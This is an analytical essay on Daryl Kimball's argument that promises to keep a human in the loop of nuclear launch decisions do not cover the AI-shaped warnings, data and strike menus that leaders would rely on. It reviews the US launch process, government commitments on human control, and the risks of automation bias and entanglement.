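# Daryl Kimball's argument for keeping a human in control of nuclear launch decisions

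## Kimball, the Arms Control Association and how a nuclear launch is decided

Daryl G. Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, argues that no machine should be allowed to decide to use nuclear weapons. Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a system cannot act until a person authorizes it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls that promise necessary but insufficient, because AI could still distort the information leaders rely on and the choices they consider before anyone authorizes a launch.

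The association is an independent, nonpartisan membership group, about five decades old, that had 13 staff in late 2024. It publishes the monthly journal *Arms Control Today*, briefs members of Congress and campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. It recently began working on AI as well, but its main aims for 2025 were older ones: keeping the limits of New START (the last treaty capping US and Russian long-range arsenals, which expired in February 2026), opposing a bigger US arsenal, preventing a return to nuclear testing and using diplomacy to restrain Iran's nuclear program (Arms Control Association, 2024). Kimball accordingly treats AI as worsening an existing danger.

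Kimball (2026) credits the research of two Arms Control Association colleagues for much of the analysis in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech he gave that July at Castel Gandolfo in Italy. Michael Klare is a senior fellow at the association, and Xiaodon Liang is the senior policy analyst who coordinates its project on AI and nuclear weapons.

### Who can order a launch

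Whether Kimball is right depends a good deal on how a launch decision works. In the United States, it relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. NC3 has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the Pentagon is replacing many of them.

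Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. In *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle traces the policy to a 1948 National Security Council decision and finds that it rests largely on tradition, with legal support from the president's role as commander in chief. The president may ask for advice but does not have to, and nobody else has to agree. Advisers must then transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

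The one legal check is that military officers must refuse an unlawful order. Knight-Boyle argues that in practice only the staff of the command center that takes the president's call, and probably the commander of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, could refuse. They would have time to ask why if the president called unexpectedly, but very little if missiles were already on their way. Such an attack would also almost certainly meet the official test of "extreme circumstances".

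### From detection to launch

Most of the planning for a nuclear launch happens years ahead. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more specific instructions, and military planners choose targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers review the resulting plans. Strategic Command then keeps them current, for example by removing a Russian missile silo from the target list if Russia dismantles it.

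In an attack, satellites would give the first sign. The Space-Based Infrared System watches the whole surface of the Earth for the heat of rocket engines and would detect a ballistic missile almost instantly. Ground stations process the signal and send it to Strategic Command in Omaha, the joint US-Canadian warning command (NORAD) in Colorado, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command judge how confident they are that the attack is real and report to their commanders. All this could take only a few minutes.

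Five ground radar stations, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles and could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, later than the satellites. They work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so agreement between the two is much better evidence than either alone. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, another report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes this double check as a requirement of the system, but it does not bind the president. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under severe time pressure may decide before the radars have provided any evidence.

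How the president hears of the attack depends on its size. C. Robert Kehler, a former commander of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the military normally brings progressively more senior people into the call until, if necessary, the president joins. In a massive surprise attack, officers would probably connect the president at once. Aides would move the president to a secure place while military and civilian advisers joined an emergency conference, although any of them might be out of reach. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference run by the senior operations officer at the Pentagon command center.

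The president's options are set out in the "black book" of prepared strikes, which is carried in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide keeps near the president at all times. Jimmy Carter found the original book too dense to use in a hurry, so planners simplified it, and a former aide to Bill Clinton later likened the result to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also wait for the incoming missiles to land, or ask for a strike that is not in the book. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly. They could not design one with hundreds of weapons in the middle of a crisis, partly because lawyers and several planning staffs would still have to review it.

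To give the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code only proves that the speaker is the president and doesn't unlock anything. The command center converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes the crews need. Knight-Boyle estimates that this step takes about one minute, and the crews would receive the message seconds later.

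Launch crews check the order against codes from a locked safe. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers share control of a squadron of 50, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused. They can launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine launch requires four people. Knight-Boyle estimates that it takes about 15 minutes, while Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put it at 12. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile after launch.

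### How much time the president has

A Russian land-based missile takes less than thirty minutes to reach the United States. Brown and Lewis subtract the launch times from that and get at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything else, including detecting the attack, checking it, finding the president and explaining the situation. This leaves much less time for the decision itself. Knight-Boyle reports expert estimates of under ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, allows two to three minutes at best after officers have ruled out a false alarm. These estimates come from outside the government and vary with how long each author allows for the earlier steps. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could leave even less time.

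The deadline comes from launch under attack, a procedure for firing nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike but before the strike destroys them. Hays uses the term differently, for a launch after the first detonations. Land-based missiles sit in fixed silos that an attacker can target, so a president who waits may lose them. Submarines are far harder to find and give the United States its most secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The president can therefore wait and still retaliate, and no rule requires a launch on warning. Hays notes that Washington deliberately leaves its intentions unclear. But in a book that Knight-Boyle quotes, William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina argue that the posture pushes a president toward launching anyway.

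The shortage of time predates AI, which matters for Kimball's case. A president with three minutes cannot examine raw satellite data, so other people and their software have to reduce it to a summary and a short list of choices.

### In, on and out of the loop

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), a fact sheet from July, distinguishes three arrangements. A human is *in* the loop when a weapon system cannot engage a target unless a human operator has selected it and authorized the attack, a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012. A human is *on* the loop when the system can choose and attack targets by itself, but a person supervises it and can step in to stop it. A human is *out* of the loop when the system is fully automated and nobody takes part in the action.

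By this standard, the American launch process has humans in the loop at several steps, since the president gives the order, officers authenticate it and crews turn the keys. But the definition was written for weapon systems and concerns selecting a target and authorizing an attack on it. It sets no limit on the software that produces the warning or drafts the options, so a president could rely on an AI system for every fact about an incoming attack and still be in the loop.

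### Where AI enters the chain

Computers have processed sensor data before it reaches people since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defense network began handling radar data automatically. By the 1970s, Hays writes, warning satellites relied on software to tell missile plumes from background clutter. Machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data rather than following rules written by engineers, is newer, and there is little public evidence about its role in nuclear command.

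In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, the commander of US Strategic Command, said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", and spoke of a potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". In March 2025 he told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, with humans keeping authority. He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of that work still lay ahead. The tone had changed by March 2026, when Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, told a House committee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it analyze and interpret "vast data streams".

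The command responsible for US nuclear forces uses AI to analyze data and regards it as important. But none of the remarks that Kimball and Hays quote mentions a specific warning system, planning tool or stage of the president's conference in which AI is used. The phrase "integral to the mission" could describe software that assesses missile launches or software that schedules maintenance.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, places the likely uses of AI well before any launch decision. Its paper *Left of Launch* identifies four areas: security and defense; intelligence and warning; modeling, simulation and data analysis; and logistics and maintenance. Some of these are far removed from a president's choice, but intelligence and warning is not, because the process leading to that choice begins there. In one CSIS example, image-recognition models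 help detect an adversary's mobile missile launchers on the move, while a human keeps the final say over nuclear use. This example describes what AI may do and does not establish that a particular system is in service.

There is even less evidence that AI is used in the later stages. Kimball warns that a president could receive a menu of countermoves "devised by algorithms", but he presents this as something some AI advocates want. Hays also discusses AI in planning, authentication and the final arming of weapons as a possibility, with benefits and risks. Neither describes an AI system that can issue, authenticate or carry out a launch order, and official US policy rules that out. Outsiders can only partly check this because the directives for certifying NC3 systems are classified.

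Kimball is sometimes less careful about this distinction than the association's own staff. In the September 2026 column, he writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing to integrate AI tools" into nuclear command and control. The fact sheet from two months earlier describes AI spreading through military operations, "including potentially" nuclear command and control. The public record supports the more cautious wording. Kimball's argument doesn't depend on the stronger wording, since a warning about where AI is heading can be sound before the systems are in place.

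### How Kimball's position developed

The association worked on the subject before Kimball made it a personal theme. Klare wrote about the automation of nuclear command in *Arms Control Today* in April 2020. At an association forum in June 2023, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called for talks among the nuclear powers on keeping a human in the loop.

Kimball took this up in November 2023, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about the first US-Chinese arms control meeting since 2018. In a short passage on AI, Kimball (2023) wrote that Sullivan's idea would require technical discussions on how AI, and "cutting-edge deep learning models" in particular, "can be banned or at least limited" so that humans keep effective control over nuclear use. At this stage, Kimball treated the talks as a way to keep a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association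 (2023) told its members that it co-hosted a discussion in Washington that same month on the risks of AI in nuclear decisions.

A year later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The association responded in its November 2024 newsletter with an unsigned item whose headline described a human in the loop as "Necessary But Insufficient". The item credits this point to a new paper by Klare and Liang. It also calls for automated "tripwires" in command systems, barriers that would stop a process from escalating toward nuclear use. In later speeches, Kimball also calls them firebreaks.

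Kimball presented the full program in his Castel Gandolfo speech of July 14, 2026, to an assembly of Nobel laureates, AI company staff and nuclear experts. It combines limits on AI with changes in nuclear posture, regular reporting by governments and new disarmament talks. His language had hardened by then. *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), the Arms Control Association's August newsletter, calls the principle "woefully insufficient". The September column summarizes the program and ends by urging Presidents Donald Trump and Xi, who were due to meet in Washington that month, to open talks on nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

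## How AI could distort a leader's judgment before a launch order

Kimball gave his longest list of dangers at Castel Gandolfo. Most of them arise before the president gives any order, and a human would still formally make the decision. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on cyber policy, reach a similar view in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argue that ordinary human fallibility, amplified by machines, may be enough to cause a catastrophe while people nominally remain in charge.

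### Less time to judge

Kimball (2025) gives his fullest account of decision time in *Film Perspective*, in a discussion of Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*. The film follows American officials through the 18 minutes before a single nuclear missile of unknown origin hits the United States. Aides pull the president out of a public event, and the vice president, the national security adviser and senior State Department officials are all missing from the emergency call. The fictional head of Strategic Command urges the president to strike every potential adversary before any of them can launch a wider attack. Kimball thinks the better choice, though still a bad one, would be to wait and find out who fired, since about 950 warheads on submarines at sea would remain available. He considers an attack with dozens or hundreds of missiles during a regional war more likely than a single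 missile, and thinks it would make the decision even harder.

Kimball argues in the 2026 speech and column that AI speeds up everything around the decision. The essay barely mentions AI, which can't make a missile arrive sooner, and the film's president would be short of time even without it. Kimball quotes a US government commission on AI, which in 2021 described how data passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon, and predicted that AI would automate some of the stages in between. Automation would produce a target or recommendation faster, but fewer people would handle the information along the way and have a chance to notice a mistake. Kimball adds that the same speed could weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

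This argument applies better to an escalating conventional war than to the last minutes before a missile lands. If both sides use AI to find and hit targets faster, a president could have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons after hours of fighting instead of days, knowing less about the enemy's intentions. Once missiles are in the air, their flight time limits how long the president has to decide, and faster software might even help.

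### Menus written by algorithms

Planners now write most of the president's options long before a crisis. Kimball fears that software could write new ones during one. The software would take in confirmed signs of an attack and produce a menu of "adaptive targeting" countermoves, meaning strikes chosen to suit the situation. He expects such menus to neglect "creative, human-centered solutions". Even a president who is free to reject the whole menu may never think of an option it leaves out.

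Kimball's film essay points out that leaders can miss options even without AI. But software could remove a useful delay. If an algorithm drafted a large new strike in a minute, the review by lawyers and planning staffs would become the slow step, and officers would be under pressure to skip it.

Some evidence suggests that a menu changes what people choose. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Slovic and Lin describe one about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. Participants could continue the war or launch a nuclear strike on a major city, which would end the war sooner with no more American troop deaths. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, 27.6%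 did. Slovic and Lin attribute this small difference to "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

The researchers then presented both strikes together and asked everyone to choose again. Support for the deadlier strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using either nuclear weapon rose to 40%. Slovic and Lin conclude that the worse option made the other look acceptable. The effect looks modest to me because, by subtraction, about 35% chose the smaller strike, only slightly more than had accepted it when it was the only option.

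The participants were members of the public, and researchers wrote the options, so the experiment can't show how a president would respond to an algorithm's list. It does show that accurate casualty figures don't guarantee a sound choice. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) also found that people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. Software that put those projected deaths at the top of the screen could therefore influence the choice even if every figure were accurate.

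Some advocates of AI in nuclear command share Kimball's doubts on this point. Sarah Mineiro, a CSIS associate, argued for using AI across almost the whole system in the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held by CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues. But she did not want generative AI to help write the response to an attack, and said it could not replace rigorous planning.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to one's own judgment or other evidence. Kimball thinks leaders under stress are especially vulnerable to it.

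Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified military aircraft, and some then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The results support Kimball's concern but suggest that the bias varies and that training might reduce it. Identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, so the experiment does not show how often a president would defer to a machine.

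Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who opposed Mineiro in the CSIS debate, cited a wartime example, the US Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with humans in the loop. Scharre said the operators were nominally in control of a complex system that they did not understand. Lack of time can also weaken human control, even when operators have no automation bias. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, mentions reports that people using Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, had too little time to check its recommendations.

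In the September column, Kimball adds that AI systems are "well known for projecting confidence when they are wrong". He gives no figures and does not distinguish between models, so it is hard to say how far this applies to software a military might use. At the CSIS debate, Scharre made the narrower point that a language model's explanation of its answer may not be the real reason for it. A plausible explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing, especially to a leader with no time to check it.

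### False confidence from combined data

Kimball relies on John "Jack" Shanahan for the danger of false confidence. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that many systems outside nuclear command also shape what its leaders believe. An image-recognition model may identify a vehicle, a language model may summarize reports about it, and other software may then combine the results into a single picture of what the enemy is doing. An error at the start can spread through every later stage, and the people reading the final assessment may not know that AI contributed to it. If several reports repeat the same mistake, they can look like independent confirmation.

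In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a talk at an Arms Control Association event that September, Shanahan said the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions. In 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making or command systems, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as already under way. His warning holds in either case, because conventional intelligence reaches the same leaders.

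A week later, CNN described an incident of roughly this kind in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning a response, but the report was false, and AI had helped produce it. Officials discovered the error shortly before a planned operation to intercept the ship, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

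The incident shows how an AI-assisted error well outside nuclear command could have caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers. It did not involve a launch decision, and people eventually caught the mistake, but the officials had more time to find it than a president would have during a missile attack.

Correct information can mislead too. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI accurately detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for something worse. Better detection would not explain why the launchers moved.

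### Wrong warning signs and tampered data

Some errors come from a model's training data. A machine-learning system for early warning would need examples of nuclear attacks, but there are hardly any, so developers would have to rely heavily on simulations. *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (Klare and Liang, 2024) describes a model that learns from thousands of simulated surprise attacks. It might pick up patterns that are common in the simulations but mean little in reality, a problem known as overfitting. For example, if the simulated attacks always began with certain radio traffic, the model could treat that traffic as a sign of attack even when it came from an exercise. Klare and Liang warn that such a model could mistake a conventional strike, or a nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of a nuclear assault.

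It may be hard to find out why a model made such a mistake. Messmer contrasts systems that follow fixed rules, whose decisions people can reproduce, with neural networks, which find patterns in ways that are difficult to explain. At the CSIS debate, Scharre said that engineers can work out what went wrong in conventional software after an accident, but that in a large neural network the explanation lies somewhere among a vast number of connections. He said that truly explainable AI would be an "absolute gamechanger", but thought it was a long way off.

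An enemy could also tamper with the training data, which is known as data poisoning. The model might then work normally in tests and fail in a crisis. Klare and Liang add that a state might take risks it would otherwise avoid if it believed it had successfully poisoned an opponent's data. None of these authors cites a case of poisoning in a nuclear warning system.

In the best-known false alarm, in September 1983, a Soviet early warning system that did not use modern machine learning reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Messmer recounts that the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken unusual sunlight through clouds for missiles. Petrov's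 superiors later reprimanded him for not following protocol.

Scharre argued that an AI system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its training led it to do, without understanding the wider context or the stakes. That is plausible for a model that receives only satellite data. But engineers could program a model to treat a five-missile attack as unlikely, and better software might have recognized the sunlight that caused the false alarm. It is harder to prepare a model for a future false alarm whose cause nobody has anticipated.

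### How much an alarm should count

A simple calculation shows why independent evidence matters so much. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in a million, that a sensor detects 99.9% of real attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.00001) ≈ 9%

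Over 10 million days, there would be about 10 real attacks and 100 false alarms. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that most alarms are false.

If a second sensor were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days. If both reported an attack, the chance that it was real would rise to about 99.99%. This is why American warning officers want a warning confirmed by both satellites and radars.

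The benefit disappears if one AI model interprets both feeds and always makes the same mistakes on both. The second alarm then adds no information, and the chance of a real attack stays near 9%, even though the president hears that two sensors agree. Even if just one in ten of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared error, two alarms would mean only about a 50% chance of a real attack.

An error in ordinary intelligence could also introduce false confidence earlier in the calculation, making a false warning far more persuasive. Suppose faulty intelligence convinced leaders that the daily chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000. Given that belief, they should consider a single alarm 99% likely to be real, although the sensor had not changed and the true figure was still 9%.

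### The case that AI makes warning safer

The same calculation also supports the case for using AI. If AI eliminated nine in ten false alarms while still detecting real attacks, a single alarm in the example would be about 50% likely to be real instead of 9%. Existing systems have produced serious false alarms without AI, so leaving them unchanged also carries risks.

Agahi (2026) gives practical examples in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors would be especially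 useful, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

AI might also give leaders more time. Mineiro argued that software could identify an incoming missile and calculate its path more quickly, so that people could spend more of the missile's flight time thinking about the consequences. Messmer agrees that this could help leaders de-escalate. If a president would otherwise have three minutes to decide, two more would be a large improvement.

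Mineiro's proposal was also fairly limited. She wanted AI to sort and classify data, and opposed letting it replace human judgment or release weapons automatically. She accepted that training data was scarce. In answer to the moderator, she said investigators could not always trace who was responsible for a faulty AI input.

Scharre supported giving leaders more time in principle but questioned whether AI would do so. A president unsure whether to trust an algorithm could spend the extra minutes arguing about it. Scharre also pointed out that developers improve self-driving cars by testing them on real roads, where some have crashed. Nobody can test a warning system in a real nuclear war, and a good record in peacetime might persuade officers to trust it in conditions it had never encountered.

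Kimball replies that militaries tend to use extra speed to operate faster. General Cotton's Senate testimony gives him some support, since Cotton promised faster decisions rather than more time to decide. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but he thinks the dangers of faster nuclear decisions and less human involvement would probably outweigh the benefits.

I find this answer more convincing for a conventional war than for missile warning.

 

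In a conventional war, each side has a reason to act before the other, so when one side saves time, both may come under more pressure to act quickly. After a missile launch, the deadline is fixed, so identifying the missile a minute sooner can give the president another minute to decide, if officers follow procedures that protect that time. Kimball offers no case in which better warning software shortened a nuclear decision.

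Kimball proposes keeping early warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, which implies that a military could still use them. Klare and Liang, however, consider it premature to rely on AI even to analyze patterns in early warning data.

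## Why Kimball says a human in the loop is not enough

A government can promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons without promising human control over the information behind that decision or the steps that carry it out. This matters to Kimball's argument because most of the dangers he lists arise before anyone gives an order.

### What governments have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) made the broadest promise, and one of the oldest, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for that year's review of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the satellites, warning teams and software that a president relies on to know what is happening.

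China has accepted a narrower commitment. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding declaration with the same broad wording, but China did not sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which China had never done before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The narrower wording may have helped win China's agreement, though China could have had other reasons for not signing the Seoul declaration.

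The U.S. Congress chose a different emphasis in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense act. The section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action in executing the president's decisions. It does not require human control over the information the president receives, and it supports using AI to make early warning networks more secure.

The Arms Control Association's fact sheet collects most of the promises. It has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

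| Who and when | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Information and execution |
| US and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons |
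| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| Russia, 2026 NPT report | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |
| US, 2026 NPT report | a human in the loop "for informing and executing" decisions | Information and execution |

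Pakistan also endorsed the broader Seoul text. The 2026 American report still mentions informing the president but drops the phrase "all actions critical to". The old wording called for human control at every critical step, while the new wording might be satisfied by one person somewhere in the chain of information. The omission could be accidental, since the administration presented the report as existing policy.

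Suppose that software combines satellite and radar data and reports an attack, no officer checks the result, and the president orders retaliation. The United States would have kept its promise with China, because the president made the decision, but broken the 2022 promise, because interpreting the data is surely critical to informing the president.

Kimball does not make this distinction clearly. His speech and column describe an international consensus about the "authorization or execution" of launches, which does not cover the information behind those decisions, although an endnote to the speech quotes the 2022 paper. He is right about what all the major powers accept, but three of them have already promised in writing to keep humans in control of the information he worries about. His case against their promise therefore has to rest on what it means in practice.

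### No agreed definitions or checks

In the September column, Kimball complains that there are "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms". Even "human in the loop" has more than one meaning. In their 2024 brief for the Arms Control Association, Klare and Liang note that it has historically meant people who "verify and analyze" what command systems report, as well as people who decide on a launch. If software took over the verifying and analyzing, there would be no human in the loop in that sense, but the Pentagon's definition would still allow it.

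A non-nuclear military program shows how little a human's approval can mean. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) cites reports that an operator using Project Maven, a Pentagon system for identifying targets, can approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. One press account described operators agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Christopher Ford, who acted as the State Department's top arms control official in 2020, says he can't judge from outside whether this is carelessness or better targeting. Either way, a human authorizes every strike. None of the promises to keep a human in control of nuclear launches sets a minimum time for review or specifies what evidence a person must see.

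Governments also disagree about wording. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", while Russia opposes using that phrase in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. Its objection is reasonable, but Russia's own promise that human judgment will play a "decisive role" is no clearer.

The promises do not require any government to report on its software or let anyone inspect it. Each government judges its own compliance, and much of the evidence is secret. Biden and Xi did not discuss how to carry out their statement, according to the Arms Control Association's newsletter that month. Section 1638 is part of an act of Congress, but it sets no penalty and creates no procedure for checking compliance.

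Kimball also complained that the nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on the subject, which has since partly changed. At their September summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments described the dialogue as covering AI's risks and benefits in general. In November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

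That agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The two governments are now talking, but still have no public definition of human control.

### The clause that disappeared

In February 2023, the United States tried to spread the broad 2022 wording to many more countries by launching a political declaration on military AI at a conference in The Hague. One of the draft's 12 points called on states to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, The Independent reported. By October, no other government had publicly endorsed the declaration, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military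 Use* (2023), a note in an international law journal.

The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* came out that November. It lists ten measures and does not mention nuclear weapons. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that many signatories did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. More than 50 countries had signed by March 2024.

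Kimball was therefore right to say in his 2026 speech that the effort "dropped references" to nuclear weapons and human control. But the association's own texts of November 2024, Klare and Liang's brief and the newsletter, wrongly say that the declaration recommends humans in the loop for all nuclear decision-making. That clause had been removed a year earlier. The brief carries a notice of a correction made the day after publication, but this error remains.

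Kimball presents the loss of the clause as one of several inadequate responses by governments, but he doesn't mention why it was dropped. According to Depp, it was dropped because countries that dislike nuclear weapons objected, and the American commitment to human control stayed in force elsewhere. The final text also added a measure on training people to resist automation bias, which Kimball should welcome.

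### When an attack on one force looks like an attack on another

Even if every government defined and kept a promise to have a human in the loop, some dangers would remain. One is entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases. An attack on a shared system can look like preparation for a nuclear strike even if the attacker only wanted to win a conventional battle.

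The Pentagon is connecting its conventional and nuclear forces more closely. According to Klare and Liang, its plan to link the services' conventional command networks lists integration with nuclear command, "where appropriate", as a main line of work. The plan would also give commanders AI software that processes battlefield data and suggests actions.

They describe how this could go wrong early in a war between two nuclear powers. One side plans a limited strike on the other's conventional forces. Today, military staff would be expected to check whether any target also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. Software with poor training data might underestimate that risk and recommend striking a command center that also carries nuclear orders. The enemy's leaders would then lose contact with part of their nuclear force and have to guess why.

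A human in the loop does not prevent this. Both countries have kept a person in charge, since a commander in the first approves a conventional strike and a leader in the second decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. A machine may not even have misinformed that leader, because the damage to the nuclear command system is real and only the intention behind it is unclear.

Kimball adds that a cyberattack could have the same effect, and that misconfigured software for conventional operations might cause an accidental nuclear launch if conventional and nuclear systems were integrated. The second risk is harder to assess because he does not explain how such an error would get past the codes and launch crews.

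Ford worries much less than Kimball about AI in nuclear command itself, but he takes entanglement very seriously. He describes leaders in such a war as playing two games at once. Destroying the enemy's command network as fast as possible is often a good move in the conventional game, but it may be a terrible one in the nuclear game, because the enemy could believe it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. Ford thinks AI will be good at the conventional game but doubts that anyone can automate the nuclear one, which depends on the fears and politics of the people on the other side.

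Entanglement is older than modern AI, and software could also reduce it. Klare and Liang accept that a planning tool might compare options faster and more thoroughly than staff officers can. For example, it could flag every target with a known nuclear role. But it would miss any role its users didn't know about, and governments have good reasons to hide which networks carry nuclear orders.

### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

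A country that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait before responding when its warning systems report one. Kimball argues that AI could weaken this confidence by helping an enemy find and track its nuclear forces, while autonomous weapons loiter close enough to attack them. The country might then strike first in a crisis or build more weapons.

Klare and Liang think mobile land-based missile launchers are likely to become vulnerable before submarines do. Finding submarines across whole oceans would require sensors that are still immature. On land, swarms of drones could watch for launchers while algorithms combined the drones' data with radar and satellite images and learned the launchers' usual routes. CSIS presented the detection of mobile launchers as a helpful use of AI, but the country that owns the launchers could see it as preparation for a first strike.

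An invented example shows how fast this confidence could fall. Suppose a country has 40 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 50% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average 20 would survive, and the chance of losing them all would be about one in a trillion. If the attacker's chance rose to 95%, only two would survive on average, and the chance of losing them all would be about 13%.

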